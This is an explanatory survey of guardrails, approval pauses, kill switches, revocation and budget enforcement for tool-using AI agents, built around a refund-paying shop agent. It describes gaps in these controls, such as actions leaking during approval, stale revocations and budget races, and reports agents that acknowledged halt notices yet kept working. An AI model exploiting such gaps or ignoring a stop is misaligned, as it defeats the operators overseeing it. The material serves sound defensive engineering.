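LangChain's component for human approval uses an after hook. According to LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the hook runs after the model replies and pauses the agent before the requested tool executes. A reviewer can approve the call, reject it, or edit the tool's name and arguments. Tools the developer has exempted from review run without a pause.

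LangChain's *Custom middleware* gives an example of a call limit that uses both kinds of hook. It ends the run before a model call if a counter is above ten, and adds one to the counter after each call. Since the counter starts at zero, the model gets eleven calls. The limit also doesn't directly cap refunds, because one model reply can request several tools. LangChain has ready-made call limits too, but neither its approval reference nor its custom middleware guide identifies the hooks they use, so only the hand-written limit can be traced here.

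When the approval component and this call limit are both installed, the framework always checks the count against ten before the model requests anything, and therefore before the approval. The order of the list affects only the counting. The counter goes up after the reviewer decides if the limit is first on the list, and before the reviewer decides if the approval component is first.

The order hardly matters for model calls, since the model has used its tokens either way. It would matter for middleware that counted refund money in an after hook. A developer who wanted approval to come first might list the approval component before the refund counter, but the counter would then run first. It would add a $90 refund to the total before the reviewer rejected the refund or reduced it to $60.

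A halt check in a before hook has the same problem as checking halt first, then permission, then budget. It runs before the wait for the reviewer and doesn't run again until the approved refund has gone out. A wrapper around the tool call is a better place for the check because the wrapper starts after approval. It can then read the stop flag and check the arguments as the reviewer left them.

A wrapper can run the code it encloses more than once. Suppose one wrapper retries a failed refund up to three times and another charges the budget. The budget wrapper charges once in total if it encloses the retry wrapper, but once per attempt if the retry wrapper encloses it. Charging once undercounts when a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, because the retry pays the customer again. Charging per attempt overcounts when the failed attempts paid nothing.

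### In TanStack AI, the first decision is final

TanStack AI is a TypeScript library that also takes a list of middleware. Before running a tool, the library goes through the list in order and stops at the first middleware that returns a decision, according to TanStack's *Middleware*. TanStack's *BeforeToolCallDecision* defines three decisions: replace the arguments, skip the tool and supply a result instead, or abort. If no middleware returns a decision, the tool runs.

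One guard can't explicitly approve a call on behalf of the others, because "allow" isn't one of the available decisions. But replacing the call's arguments has much the same effect because, according to an earlier version of TanStack's guide, the remaining middleware doesn't run for that call.

Suppose the shop has middleware that fills in a missing currency on refund requests, followed by middleware that enforces the $100 limit. If a request already includes the currency, the first middleware returns no decision and the second enforces the limit. If the model left the currency out, the first middleware adds it and the second never runs, so the limit isn't enforced.

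Putting the limit first fixes this case, because adding a currency doesn't change the amount. It doesn't help when the edit changes something a guard needs to check, such as the card, because no middleware runs after the edit. The developer then has to put the edit and the check in the same middleware, or check the card inside the refund tool.

A cache can also keep a guard from running. TanStack provides one that stores the results of successful tool calls and returns "skip" when it has a stored result. The tool then doesn't run, so it has no new outside effects. But if the cache comes before the permission check, an agent could keep reading a customer's record after losing access, until the stored copy expires, which takes 60 seconds in TanStack's example.

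Alloy, a framework for the Elixir programming language, follows the same rule. The first middleware to edit, block or halt a call ends the evaluation.

### OpenAI's guardrails start alongside the agent

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an input guardrail checks the user's request, sometimes with a second model, and raises an error if the request is forbidden. By default, the guardrail starts at the same time as the agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may therefore have used tokens or run tools before the error is raised.

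Suppose a guardrail needs two seconds to detect a fraudulent refund request. Meanwhile, the agent takes 1.5 seconds to request the order lookup and another 1.5 seconds to request the refund. The guardrail trips between the two requests, so the agent has read the order but has not paid the refund. If the guardrail takes four seconds on a busy day, the agent pays the refund before the guardrail raises an error.

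Users ran into this before they had a way to prevent it. One user of version 0.1.0 of the Python library reported that the guardrail raised its error correctly but that OpenAI's traces showed tools running afterwards. The user had expected the agent to stop at once without calling any tools.

The library later got a setting that makes the guardrail finish before the model starts, but parallel execution remained the default. RVV-karma, a contributor who documented the setting on GitHub, wrote that it was released in version 0.5.x and that one reason to use it is to prevent race conditions, which are faults where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

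OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that checks block the agent when starting it is too costly or risky, and run in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". Drafting a reply can reasonably be called speculative, since the application can throw the draft away, but issuing a refund can't. For an agent that can pay people, blocking seems the better choice, even if it adds two seconds to every conversation.

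The SDK also lets developers mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run pauses and saves its state until the application approves or rejects the call. A slow input guardrail is much less harmful if the refund tool needs approval.

Tool guardrails check the arguments or results of the function tools they are attached to, but they don't cover every kind of action an agent can take. They matter most when several agents share the work, because an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain. If a reception agent hands a customer over to a refund agent, the refund agent's input guardrail doesn't run. For such cases, OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

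Running checks in parallel with one another is much safer than running them in parallel with the agent, provided the agent waits for all of them to finish. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends parallel checks when they are independent and share no state, in which case their order doesn't affect the outcome. Two checks that draw on the same refund budget share state, so the recommendation doesn't cover them.

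### Published reasons for a fixed order

Framework documentation usually gives the order of the checks without much justification. A few research designs do give reasons, of varying quality.

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, presents the Agentic Reference Monitor, or ARM, as part of a study of how refusals can leak information. ARM checks each tool call in four layers:

- The first layer has limits that apply whatever the agent did before and whatever the operator wants. It refuses text arguments over 10,000 characters, paths to sensitive files, anything that looks like a password or key, tools whose definition has changed since their first use, and any tool called more than 100 times in a session.
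- The second traces where the call's inputs came from.
- The third derives limits from the tool's own definition, such as a maximum of 100 characters in a field named "note".
- The fourth applies the operator's rules, including call budgets.

Evaluation stops as soon as any layer refuses the call, and the call goes through only if all four layers pass it. Chinaei describes the order as going from unconditional checks to those that depend on the call's history and the operator's policy. This order makes the monitor easier to understand, but it can't change which calls get through as long as the layers only read state. It also saves little time, since all four layers together took less than a millisecond in Chinaei's tests.

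The order could matter for the two counters. The limit of 100 calls is meant to catch a runaway agent, so it makes sense that it is checked in the first layer, where it can count attempts that a later layer refuses. The call budget is checked in the last layer, which also makes sense because a budget should usually count only calls that go ahead. Chinaei doesn't give this as a reason for the order.

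The control-room simulation *NRT-Bench* applies ten guardrails in sequence. It first checks where a message came from, then classifies the requested action and applies the policy for that class. The language-model advisor, the lock on forbidden alarms, and a limit on messages per sender come near the end.

The classifier has to run before the policy check, because the policy check looks up its rule by the action's class. The simulator reports a configuration error if someone turns on the policy check without the classifier. This dependency is a stronger reason than any of ARM's, because the reverse order wouldn't work.

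The lock comes after the advisor so that it stays in force when someone overrides the advisor's veto, which is a less convincing reason. A lock placed before the advisor would stop a forbidden suppression just as well, unless the override also canceled earlier refusals. A clear advantage of a late lock is that it can catch a forbidden action that an earlier guardrail created by modifying the request. In the simulation, the lock's position may make little difference, because an always-on classifier rejects these suppressions before any optional guardrail runs.

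The two designs also put rate limits at opposite ends. ARM's is in the first layer, while the one in *NRT-Bench* comes after the advisor, so it can't stop a flood of messages from triggering language model calls. *NRT-Bench* gives no reason for this order.

*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that runs the checks needing the least computation first. The gateway is a proxy that inspects calls between the harness and its tools. The first four of its six layers are quick checks of things like the request's format and the agent's level of trust, so the gateway rejects obviously invalid requests before calling a language model. The steps that don't use a model take only about 11 microseconds in total, so they belong at the front even if they rarely refuse anything.

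*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes checking the request's format first, then policy, then risks such as sending out sensitive data, and finally the budget, just before the tool runs. This is where the budget check belongs in the shop example. But neither this pipeline nor ARM's checks whether someone has stopped the agent.

The frameworks also differ in what they do with a call that no rule or guard decides:

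| System | How it combines checks | Who can override whom | When nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Fixed steps, with deny rules before ask rules before allow rules | Deny rules override hook approvals, permission modes and allow rules. A mod can override a deny rule on some personal setups | The callback decides. In default mode without one, calls that need approval fail |
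| LangChain | List order for before hooks, reverse order for after hooks, nesting for wrappers | An outer wrapper can keep the inner ones from running. A reviewer can edit or reject a call | The tool runs |
| TanStack AI | The first decision ends the evaluation | The first middleware to return a decision overrides everything after it | The tool runs |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, or before it. Tool guardrails and approvals apply to individual tools | A tripped guardrail stops the run but can't undo a finished action. A reviewer can reject a call marked for approval | The tool runs |
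| ARM, by Chinaei | All four layers must pass the call | Any layer can refuse, and no other layer can reverse it | The call goes through |

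## Stopping an agent while its actions are under way

When the support manager presses stop, the shop's agent may have one refund waiting for a supervisor, another in a queue for tonight's payments, and a third on its way to the payment service. The stop may prevent the agent from starting anything new, and may also cancel the queued refund and any work the agent has handed to other agents. The manager probably expects that no more money will leave the shop, but that is harder to achieve. A system can shut down the agent and still pay the queued refund, or empty the queue while the payment service completes a refund it has already accepted.

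### Asking the model to stop

Telling an agent to stop is the easiest way to stop it, but the agent may carry on. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine server check that took several commands, and sent a halt notice after the first or second one. Agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. In half of the runs, the notice was a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. In the other half, the notice was at the end of a command's output, and no agent mentioned it.

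On the same setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. The differences between the three models show that how reliably a request to stop works depends on the model that receives it. All three models are old, so a current model may stop at a different rate.

Munirathinam also tested a harness that ends the agent's loop when the notice appears. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while asking the agent to stop worked in 23% of runs on the same task. This is expected, since a model can't run a command without the harness. But ending the loop only prevents new actions, so it doesn't affect a refund that the harness has already sent.

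### What the frameworks' stop controls do

Agent frameworks have their own controls for pausing a run until someone approves an action, canceling a run, and setting a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether these controls actually stop actions in LangGraph (Python and JavaScript), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI.

Khan wrote down what an operator would expect from such controls as four rules:

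- While a run is paused for approval, none of its actions that need approval take effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat an action.
- Once the caller learns that a run has been canceled or has timed out, nothing further from that run takes effect.

No vendor promises all of this. Khan infers the rules from the controls' names, the documentation and practitioners' advice. Khan calls the failures a mismatch with expectations and leaves open whether each one is a bug.

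The tests examine the framework's behavior, so they use no language model. Each is a tiny workflow in which an ordinary function stands in for a tool. The function writes to a log at the point where a real tool could no longer undo its action, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. The log then shows whether the action happened before or after the stop. Khan got the same verdicts in at least three separate environments.

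| Framework | Action running beside an approval pause | Tool on a worker thread after cancellation | Tool still running at a timeout | Action completed before the pause, on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Takes effect | Takes effect | Takes effect | Happens twice |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Takes effect | Any tool takes effect | Takes effect | Happens twice |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Takes effect | Takes effect | Stops | Happens once |
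| Microsoft Agent Framework | Takes effect | Takes effect | Takes effect | Happens once |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Takes effect | Takes effect | Stops, or the SDK refuses to set the timeout | Happens once |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Takes effect | Takes effect, and the caller has to wait for it | Not tested |

An approval pause can fail when an agent runs several actions at once, a problem Khan calls a sibling leak. Suppose the agent requests a $400 refund, which needs a supervisor's approval, and in the same step emails the customer that the money is coming. The pause holds the refund but not the email, so if the supervisor says no, the customer has already read the promise.

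Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find the limits of this failure. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval did, nor did any of the 331 that ran in parallel but were due in a later step. Waiting for approval therefore blocks actions in later steps, but not the other actions in the current step. A faster supervisor couldn't stop those, because they finish before the framework can accept a decision.

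Whether a running tool can be cancelled depends on how the developer wrote it. A Python framework can't interrupt a tool that runs on a worker thread, so the tool keeps running until it finishes, even after the caller has received confirmation of the cancellation. The same tool written as a coroutine, which regularly returns control to the framework, stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tried it. An operator with a stop button can't see which kind of tool is running.

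Developers could switch to Temporal, an engine that records completed steps so that long jobs survive a crash. In Khan's tests, it didn't repeat actions when it resumed. But while one branch waited for approval, an action in a parallel branch still took effect, and canceling a blocking task worked only if the task regularly reported back to the engine. Temporal documents this limit on cancellation and doesn't claim that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

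### How often the leak would happen

Khan then ran LangGraph with four language models on three tasks likely to trigger the leak. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none.

The test workflow always put the consequential action on a branch beside the approval pause, so the action leaked every time a model requested it together with another call. The 215 therefore measure how often these models, which are no longer current, bundle their requests, not how often approvals fail in real deployments.

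On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that Khan didn't write, the agents mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches with a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two or more consequential calls into 9 of its 52 batches. But when a task plainly required two consequential actions, like deploying code and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and telling them about it also requires two such actions.

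Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly repeated actions and trouble with several simultaneous pauses. None describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding whether to allow it. This kind of failure may be rare, or people may not notice it.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. Before a tool does anything irreversible, it submits the action to SoundGate and waits for a release. The submission identifies the run and the action, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then checks, in this order:

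1. If someone has canceled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repeat.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action. Otherwise, it releases it.

When an approval arrives for a held action, SoundGate checks again whether the run has been canceled. For example, if a manager stops a run while a refund is awaiting approval, the refund won't go through even if a supervisor later approves it.

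With SoundGate in place, nothing leaked in the 1,200 live runs. Since a gate that refuses everything would also pass this test, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval. All 20 changes the agent submitted went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The sample is small, but there's no obvious reason a larger one would differ.

If a framework runs actions in parallel and a pause suspends only one branch, its developers can make the other consequential actions wait, accept that they may run during the pause, or require clearance at the moment each action takes effect. The clearance gate could be built into the framework, but Khan prefers an external one because a single installation covers several frameworks and doesn't depend on each framework's developers shipping a fix and keeping it.

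SoundGate can hold only actions that tools submit to it, and it can't recall an action after releasing it. In an early version, resubmitting a held action without the approval requirement could release it, and a later approval could then release it a second time. Randomized testing exposed the bug, and the fix was to keep the original hold whenever an action is resubmitted.

### A kill switch that every action reads

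A kill switch withdraws an agent's authority at once. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that checks the switch every time an agent asks to act. If a manager presses stop just after a refund has passed the check, that refund still goes out, but the next one fails. If the system only stopped renewing the agent's credentials, the agent would keep its authority until the current ones expired, which takes minutes in the paper's design.

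The check adds a step to every request, even when nobody has pressed stop. Oswal and Cadeddu conclude that it must add little overhead, and note that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. They give no timings, but Khan reports that SoundGate takes about 36 nanoseconds to refuse an action from a canceled run. The full exchange with a Python program on the same machine takes about 53 microseconds, or 0.03% of the duration of a 200-millisecond payment.

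Reading the switch takes longer when it is on another machine. Keeping a local copy of its state avoids that wait, but a stop then has no effect until the copy is refreshed. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) measures this delay for a broker that holds the credentials for changing cloud infrastructure and makes approved changes on an agent's behalf. The broker checks with a central service every five seconds whether earlier approvals still stand, and keeps the answer for up to five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, before the broker rejected every request.

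An agent that makes two calls a second could complete about five calls during the average delay of 2.6 seconds. During the longest delay, 5.2 seconds, it could complete ten or eleven, depending on when the first call falls. If each call were a $100 refund, the shop could lose $1,100 after the manager pressed stop.

Checking the local copy instead of asking the central service saves little time compared with the delay the broker already adds. The local check takes 0.03 milliseconds and the central one takes 2.40, while the broker adds 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change at Amazon Web Services. Asking the central service would give an up-to-date answer and increase either delay by less than a tenth. He and Yu worry about the load on the central service when thousands of brokers poll it.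 A shop that pays a few refunds a minute doesn't have this problem, and would make fewer requests by asking before each refund than by polling every five seconds.

The broker fails closed, so if it loses contact with the central service, it rejects everything once its copy expires. Otherwise, an attacker could keep a stopped agent running by cutting the connection. A stop affects all agents, because it raises a single global number and invalidates every approval issued under the old one. It doesn't recall credentials the broker has already obtained, which remain valid for 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on Amazon Web Services, although the broker limits what they can do.

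*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) generalizes the sum above. If an agent makes v calls per unit of time and a revoked credential keeps working for a time T, the agent can make up to v × T calls after the revocation. In a simulation with 100 calls per time step and credentials that lasted 60 steps, this came to 6,000 calls. Sending the revocation immediately, with a network delay of five steps, reduced it to 500.

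Parakhin's alternative is to limit how many times a credential works before the agent has to renew it. A credential good for n calls allows at most n calls after a revocation, however fast the agent is. With n = 50, the simulated agent made 50. If the shop issued credentials for five refunds at a time, a stopped agent could pay no more than five. But the limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with three of them could pay fifteen. The limit also doesn't restrict how long a revoked credential keeps working. An agent that makes one call an hour could use a 50-call credential for two days after revocation, so it makes sense to add an expiry time.

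### Six stages of a revocation

Larger systems check calls at several gateways, each with its own copy of the agent's permissions. A revocation has to reach all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

- **C0:** The service that issued the authority records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sender puts a signed notice in a queue that survives a crash.
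- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiver verifies the notice and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** No forbidden effect occurs through any of these gateways during a stated period.

A dashboard could show "revoked" at any of these stages, but the first four can't prove that the agent has stopped. Liu and colleagues compare two cases with identical records up to C3. Every gateway gets the update in the first case, but in the second, one gateway never gets it and keeps accepting calls. Anyone who sees only the records up to C3 can't tell the cases apart, and would be wrong to report the revocation as "complete" in the second.

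They then created the second case on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each sent updates to four gateways, and the experimenters cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 calls went through in every round, and each one created a file or a database entry. When they restored the link, all calls failed. The 112 calls were the ones assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the figure illustrates the effect of such a fault but does not measure how often it occurs.

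Another test used an agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, that could react to refusals. The experimenters revoked its authority after its first tool call. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, and all of them failed. In another 20 runs where the last handoff was missing, it made 344 more calls, which all went through and caused 145 changes to files and databases. The two groups of runs took different courses, so the ratio between the totals isn't meaningful, but the agent evidently had less to do when its calls were refused.

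Receipts from every gateway aren't quite enough either, because a call may have gone through before the last receipt arrived. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that also checks for actual effects, and tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating C3 as completion wrongly reported success in seven cases, and treating C4 as completion did so in five. The monitor made no mistakes, but its own developers had written the cases. Its results cover only the gateways, calls and period that someone has listed in advance.

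While receipts are outstanding, an operator can pause new calls, send each one through a central check, or end the affected tasks. Liu and colleagues don't recommend any single option for every system. In the shop, the operator could reasonably pause refunds and let order lookups continue.

### Queued and delegated work

Some of the work an agent starts can continue after the agent has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees the agent's process exit. Later, a remote worker picks up the message and turns the reservation into a completed transaction.

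Everything the operator saw was accurate, but the confirmation meant only that the system had accepted a request to cancel. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, both treat cancellation as such a request. Ending one process doesn't affect work on other machines, and revoking a token may not affect other credentials derived from it or work that a provider has already accepted.

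Shutting down everything the agent has touched is a poor solution because other agents may be using the same worker. The shop's refund agent, for example, might share a worker with an agent that pays suppliers. Zhu and Wang propose two steps. A central record first retires the stopped agent's authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each provider then installs a fence that blocks any action still relying on that authority. The shared worker can continue paying suppliers under its other authority, but it must explicitly switch to it. It can't use its permission to pay suppliers to finish the stopped agent's refunds.

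Messages in transit are easy to miss. One provider may report an empty queue just after sending a message, and another just before receiving it. The protocol therefore matches every message sent with a record that someone accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

An attempt to stop an agent ends in one of three verdicts: the old authority can cause no new effects, it still can, or the evidence doesn't settle the question. Waiting longer without new evidence never shows that the stop succeeded. If a provider offers no way to query its work, block it or let it expire, the verdict is always the third, and an organization that uses such a provider should know this before it needs to stop an agent.

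Zhu and Wang tested the design in a simulation without real providers. An action scheduled before the stop still took effect in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that only retired the authority. It did not take effect in either run that added the fence, nor in a run with a restart or one with an outdated process. A few scripted runs can confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they can't show how well it would work with real payment services.

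### Halt first, last or both

As the six-order example showed, a halt check should run both before and after a long approval. SoundGate runs it at both points, with very little overhead.

The late check needs fresher information than the early one. If the early check relies on a copy that is five seconds old, at worst a supervisor reviews a refund that won't go out, but relying on that copy at the late check may let the shop pay a refund that should have been stopped. When querying the central service takes substantial resources, the late check should get the fresh answer.

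The last check should run just before the action takes effect, which may be long after the agent requested it. If a refund is queued for tonight, the check should run when a worker takes it out of the queue to pay it. A stop can still arrive between that check and the payment, and then only a check at the payment service itself, like Zhu and Wang's fence, can block the payment.

### When it is better to let an action finish

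Stopping halfway can leave things worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose the agent is selling a customer a replacement kettle. It first authorizes $60 on the customer's card, which sets the money aside, and later captures the payment, which collects it. A stop between these steps ties up the customer's $60 for an order that will never ship. Khan acknowledges that SoundGate doesn't help here. SoundGate treats the two steps as separate actions, so it can allow the authorization and then refuse the capture, leaving the $60 on hold.

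Under the rule that comes with Munirathinam's halt notice, an agent stopped partway through an action should take only the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, then report what it has done. This works if the agent is reliable and somebody stopped it for an unrelated reason. If the manager stopped it because it was obeying a fraudster, the rule lets that agent decide what counts as a safe state.

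It seems better for developers to write the closing steps in advance and have separate software carry them out. For the kettle, the closing step is to release the $60. With SoundGate, this software would need its own run, because the gate refuses everything from the canceled run.

How much the agent may finish should also depend on why someone stopped it. Munirathinam's notice has a field for the reason, with values such as "budget-exceeded" and "compromise-suspected". An agent that has run out of budget can usually complete the sale it is working on. If the manager suspects fraud, the harness should refuse the next action immediately, even if someone then has to sort out a few half-finished orders by hand.

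## Charging a budget before an action runs

A permission check usually only has to read data. For example, a rule that refunds go only to the original card gives the same answer however many refunds the agent requests at once. A budget check also has to update the remaining budget, because each refund it allows leaves less money for the next. Other calls, other agents and maintenance jobs may be changing that budget at the same time. Model calls are harder to budget for because the provider charges for the text the model generates, so the price isn't known beforehand.

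### Three refunds against one balance

Suppose the shop has $60 left in its refund budget, and the agent requests three refunds of $31 each in one reply. The harness runs the three calls in parallel. The first budget check reads $60 and approves the first refund. The other two checks read the balance before the harness has recorded the first payment, so they also read $60 and approve their refunds. The shop pays $93.

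Reordering the halt, permission and budget checks wouldn't have helped, because in each of the six orders, all three calls can read the balance before any of them changes it.

liter-llm, a library for calling language models, documents this race in its own spending limit. The "hard" limit refuses requests once recorded spending reaches it, but the library records a cost only after the response arrives. The documentation therefore calls the limit "best-effort" under concurrent load.

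Even an agent that makes one call at a time can overspend if the check only looks at past spending. LiteLLM is a proxy that forwards requests to model providers. An example in its documentation, *Budgets, Rate Limits*, sets a daily limit of $0.0000001 for one model. The first request should succeed even though it costs more than the limit, and the proxy should reject the second. The overspend is at most the cost of one call if calls run one at a time, but it can be the cost of ten if ten run at once.

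Scheduled jobs can interfere with the balance too. LiteLLM *v1.84.4* fixed the job that resets spending when a new budget period begins. For some keys, the job had been failing silently, which froze the spending figure and caused a brief gap in enforcement.

### Reserve first, settle afterwards

To fix this, the harness reads the balance and subtracts from it in one indivisible, or atomic, step before the call runs. It subtracts the most that the call could cost, an amount called the reservation. When the call finishes, the harness replaces the reservation with the actual cost and returns the difference, which is called settlement. In the shop, the harness reserves $31 for the first refund, leaving $29. It refuses the other two because each would exceed the remaining balance, so the shop pays $31.

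Let B be the budget, s the amount already settled and h the amount held in open reservations. A call that can cost at most e may start only if

s + h + e ≤ B.

Starting the call adds e to h. If the call costs c, the harness subtracts e from h and adds c to s. As long as c never exceeds e, this update can't raise s + h, so spending never exceeds B.

For a refund, e and c are both the refund amount. For a model call, e must be calculated from the length of the input and the maximum length of the output. According to Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026), the cap is reliable only if the estimate covers the whole input and the provider respects the output limit, reports usage honestly and keeps its prices unchanged during the run.

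Reasoning models don't meet the condition about output, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. This reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible text. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own limits on reasoning.

A provider that reports too little usage is harder to handle, because the harness has only the reported figures. In simulations where the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the real bill after every three calls reduced the number over budget to 593 and the average excess to 22.9%.

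A high estimate helps keep spending under the cap, but it reserves money that other requests could use. LiteLLM used to reserve everything left in a budget for any request that set no maximum output, so a single request could block all the others until it finished. Version 1.84.0 limits how much each request reserves.

Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the request in bytes and reserves, on average, 6.2 times the actual cost. Counting with the provider's tokenizer brings the reservation to within about 10% of the cost but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call.

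Over-reserving matters most when a budget is nearly used up. In a trial with the agent framework Rig, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. The guard allowed 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused the other 18. The average task had cost about $0.0018, so the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for five more. But the guard was reserving about $0.0104 per task, 5.64 times the actual cost, so the remaining budget was too small for even one more reservation.

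### A catalog of overruns

Developers report budget failures in public. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of the 167 candidates, Khan kept the 110 that described a loss, how the failure happened, or a maintainer's admission that the problem existed. These were 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature and 5 borderline cases. One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss in the set, and another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code.

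Khan also sorted all 110 entries by what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent kept retrying | 27 |
| Costs were missing or hard to see | 22 |
| The model's input kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplied the cost | 13 |
| The framework had no budget feature | 12 |
| Several agents drew on one budget | 11 |
| The framework ignored a setting meant for the provider | 6 |
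| Images or other media inflated the input | 6 |

These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the entries independently, agreement was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two raters agreed much more, at 0.84, on simpler labels such as "fixed bug" and "feature request". But the figure of 63 doesn't come from those labels, so it hasn't had the same check.

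The catalog also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan picked projects partly because they had them. It does suggest that the race causes a minority of overruns, since runaway retries appear more than twice as often as shared budgets. A reservation can't prevent a retry loop, but it limits the bill.

### The race in an experiment

Khan then reproduced the race with real model calls. Three child agents ran at once under a shared cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The guard estimated each call at 31 units, but a call cost 23. Khan tested four implementations, one of them at two different caps. Each row of the table covers 30 trials.

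| Implementation | Cap | Calls admitted, of 3 | Average spend | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unprotected counter let all three children read the same balance, and they used 69 units against a cap of 60. If each call had used its full estimate, the total would have been 93, as in the shop. A lock lets only one child use the counter at a time, so each child can check the balance and reserve units before another reads it. Usage was so low with the locked Rust counter because Khan ran it with a much shorter prompt.

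The model ran at its most predictable setting, which made the 30 trials nearly identical, so the result shows that the race happens under these conditions but not how often it would happen elsewhere. In further runs with different caps, the unprotected counter allowed overspending whenever the three calls together cost more than the cap.

The split version relies on the programming language Rust, whose compiler can treat a budget as a value with a single owner. A program that copies the budget, or uses it again after giving it away, doesn't compile. Khan wrote the unprotected pattern three ways in Rust, and the compiler rejected all three.

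This version also refused work that would have fitted. Dividing 60 units among three children gave each 20, less than the estimated 31 per call, so none could start. The full 60 units would have covered two calls at 23 each. The locked counter admitted one call. It would have admitted two if the second child had waited for the first to finish, because settling the first call at 23 leaves 37 units, enough to reserve another 31.

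Most of the protection comes from reserving budget before the call, which doesn't require Rust. Khan tested a single agent in a retry loop with five existing controls. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limited the number of steps, while LiteLLM's proxy and a callback tracked dollars after each call. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs. The Rust budget and a four-line Python counter using the same estimates never went over. Rust also protects against a developer forgetting the lock when several agents share a budget.

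### Splitting a budget among agents

Splitting a budget among agents prevents double spending because no two agents hold the same money. Suppose an agent with $60 hands work to two others and gives them $20 each. It first subtracts both amounts from its own allowance, so it keeps $20 and the three allowances still total $60. The agents can then run at the same time without reading each other's balances.

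*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that splits budgets for tokens, tool calls and dollars among agents. An agent with a limit on any of these can't give another agent an unlimited allowance of it, since it could then escape its own cap by delegating.

Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so subtracting a negative share from the parent's allowance increased that allowance. The code that runs the agent also let it continue after its dollar budget ran out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults by requiring all amounts to be finite and zero or more, and by stopping a run once any limited amount reaches zero.

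The first fault broke the rule that the shares add up to the original budget. With the second, the shares still added up, but nothing enforced them. So even a correct split needs a check that compares each agent's allowance with what the agent is about to spend.

Sikaroudi also turns off parallel tool calls, so each call starts from the state the previous one left. This removes the race within one agent but makes the agent wait for each tool in turn. The experiments on the library test whether an airline agent gets a customer's "yes" before changing a booking, but don't test the library's budgets. With customers who pushed back, the standard agent skipped this step in 13 of 50 tasks on GPT-4.1, and the agent using the library never did.

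A shared pool wastes less money than fixed shares. In the Rig trial, Khan also ran four agents on one $0.05 pool, with a reservation for every call. They made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls and spent $0.04 in total. At the average price, the busiest agent used about $0.019, more than the $0.0125 an equal split would have given it. But a pool also lets one busy agent use money that the others need. Fixed shares make sense for the shop if one agent pays refunds and another pays suppliers, while several copies of the refund agent could reasonably share a pool.

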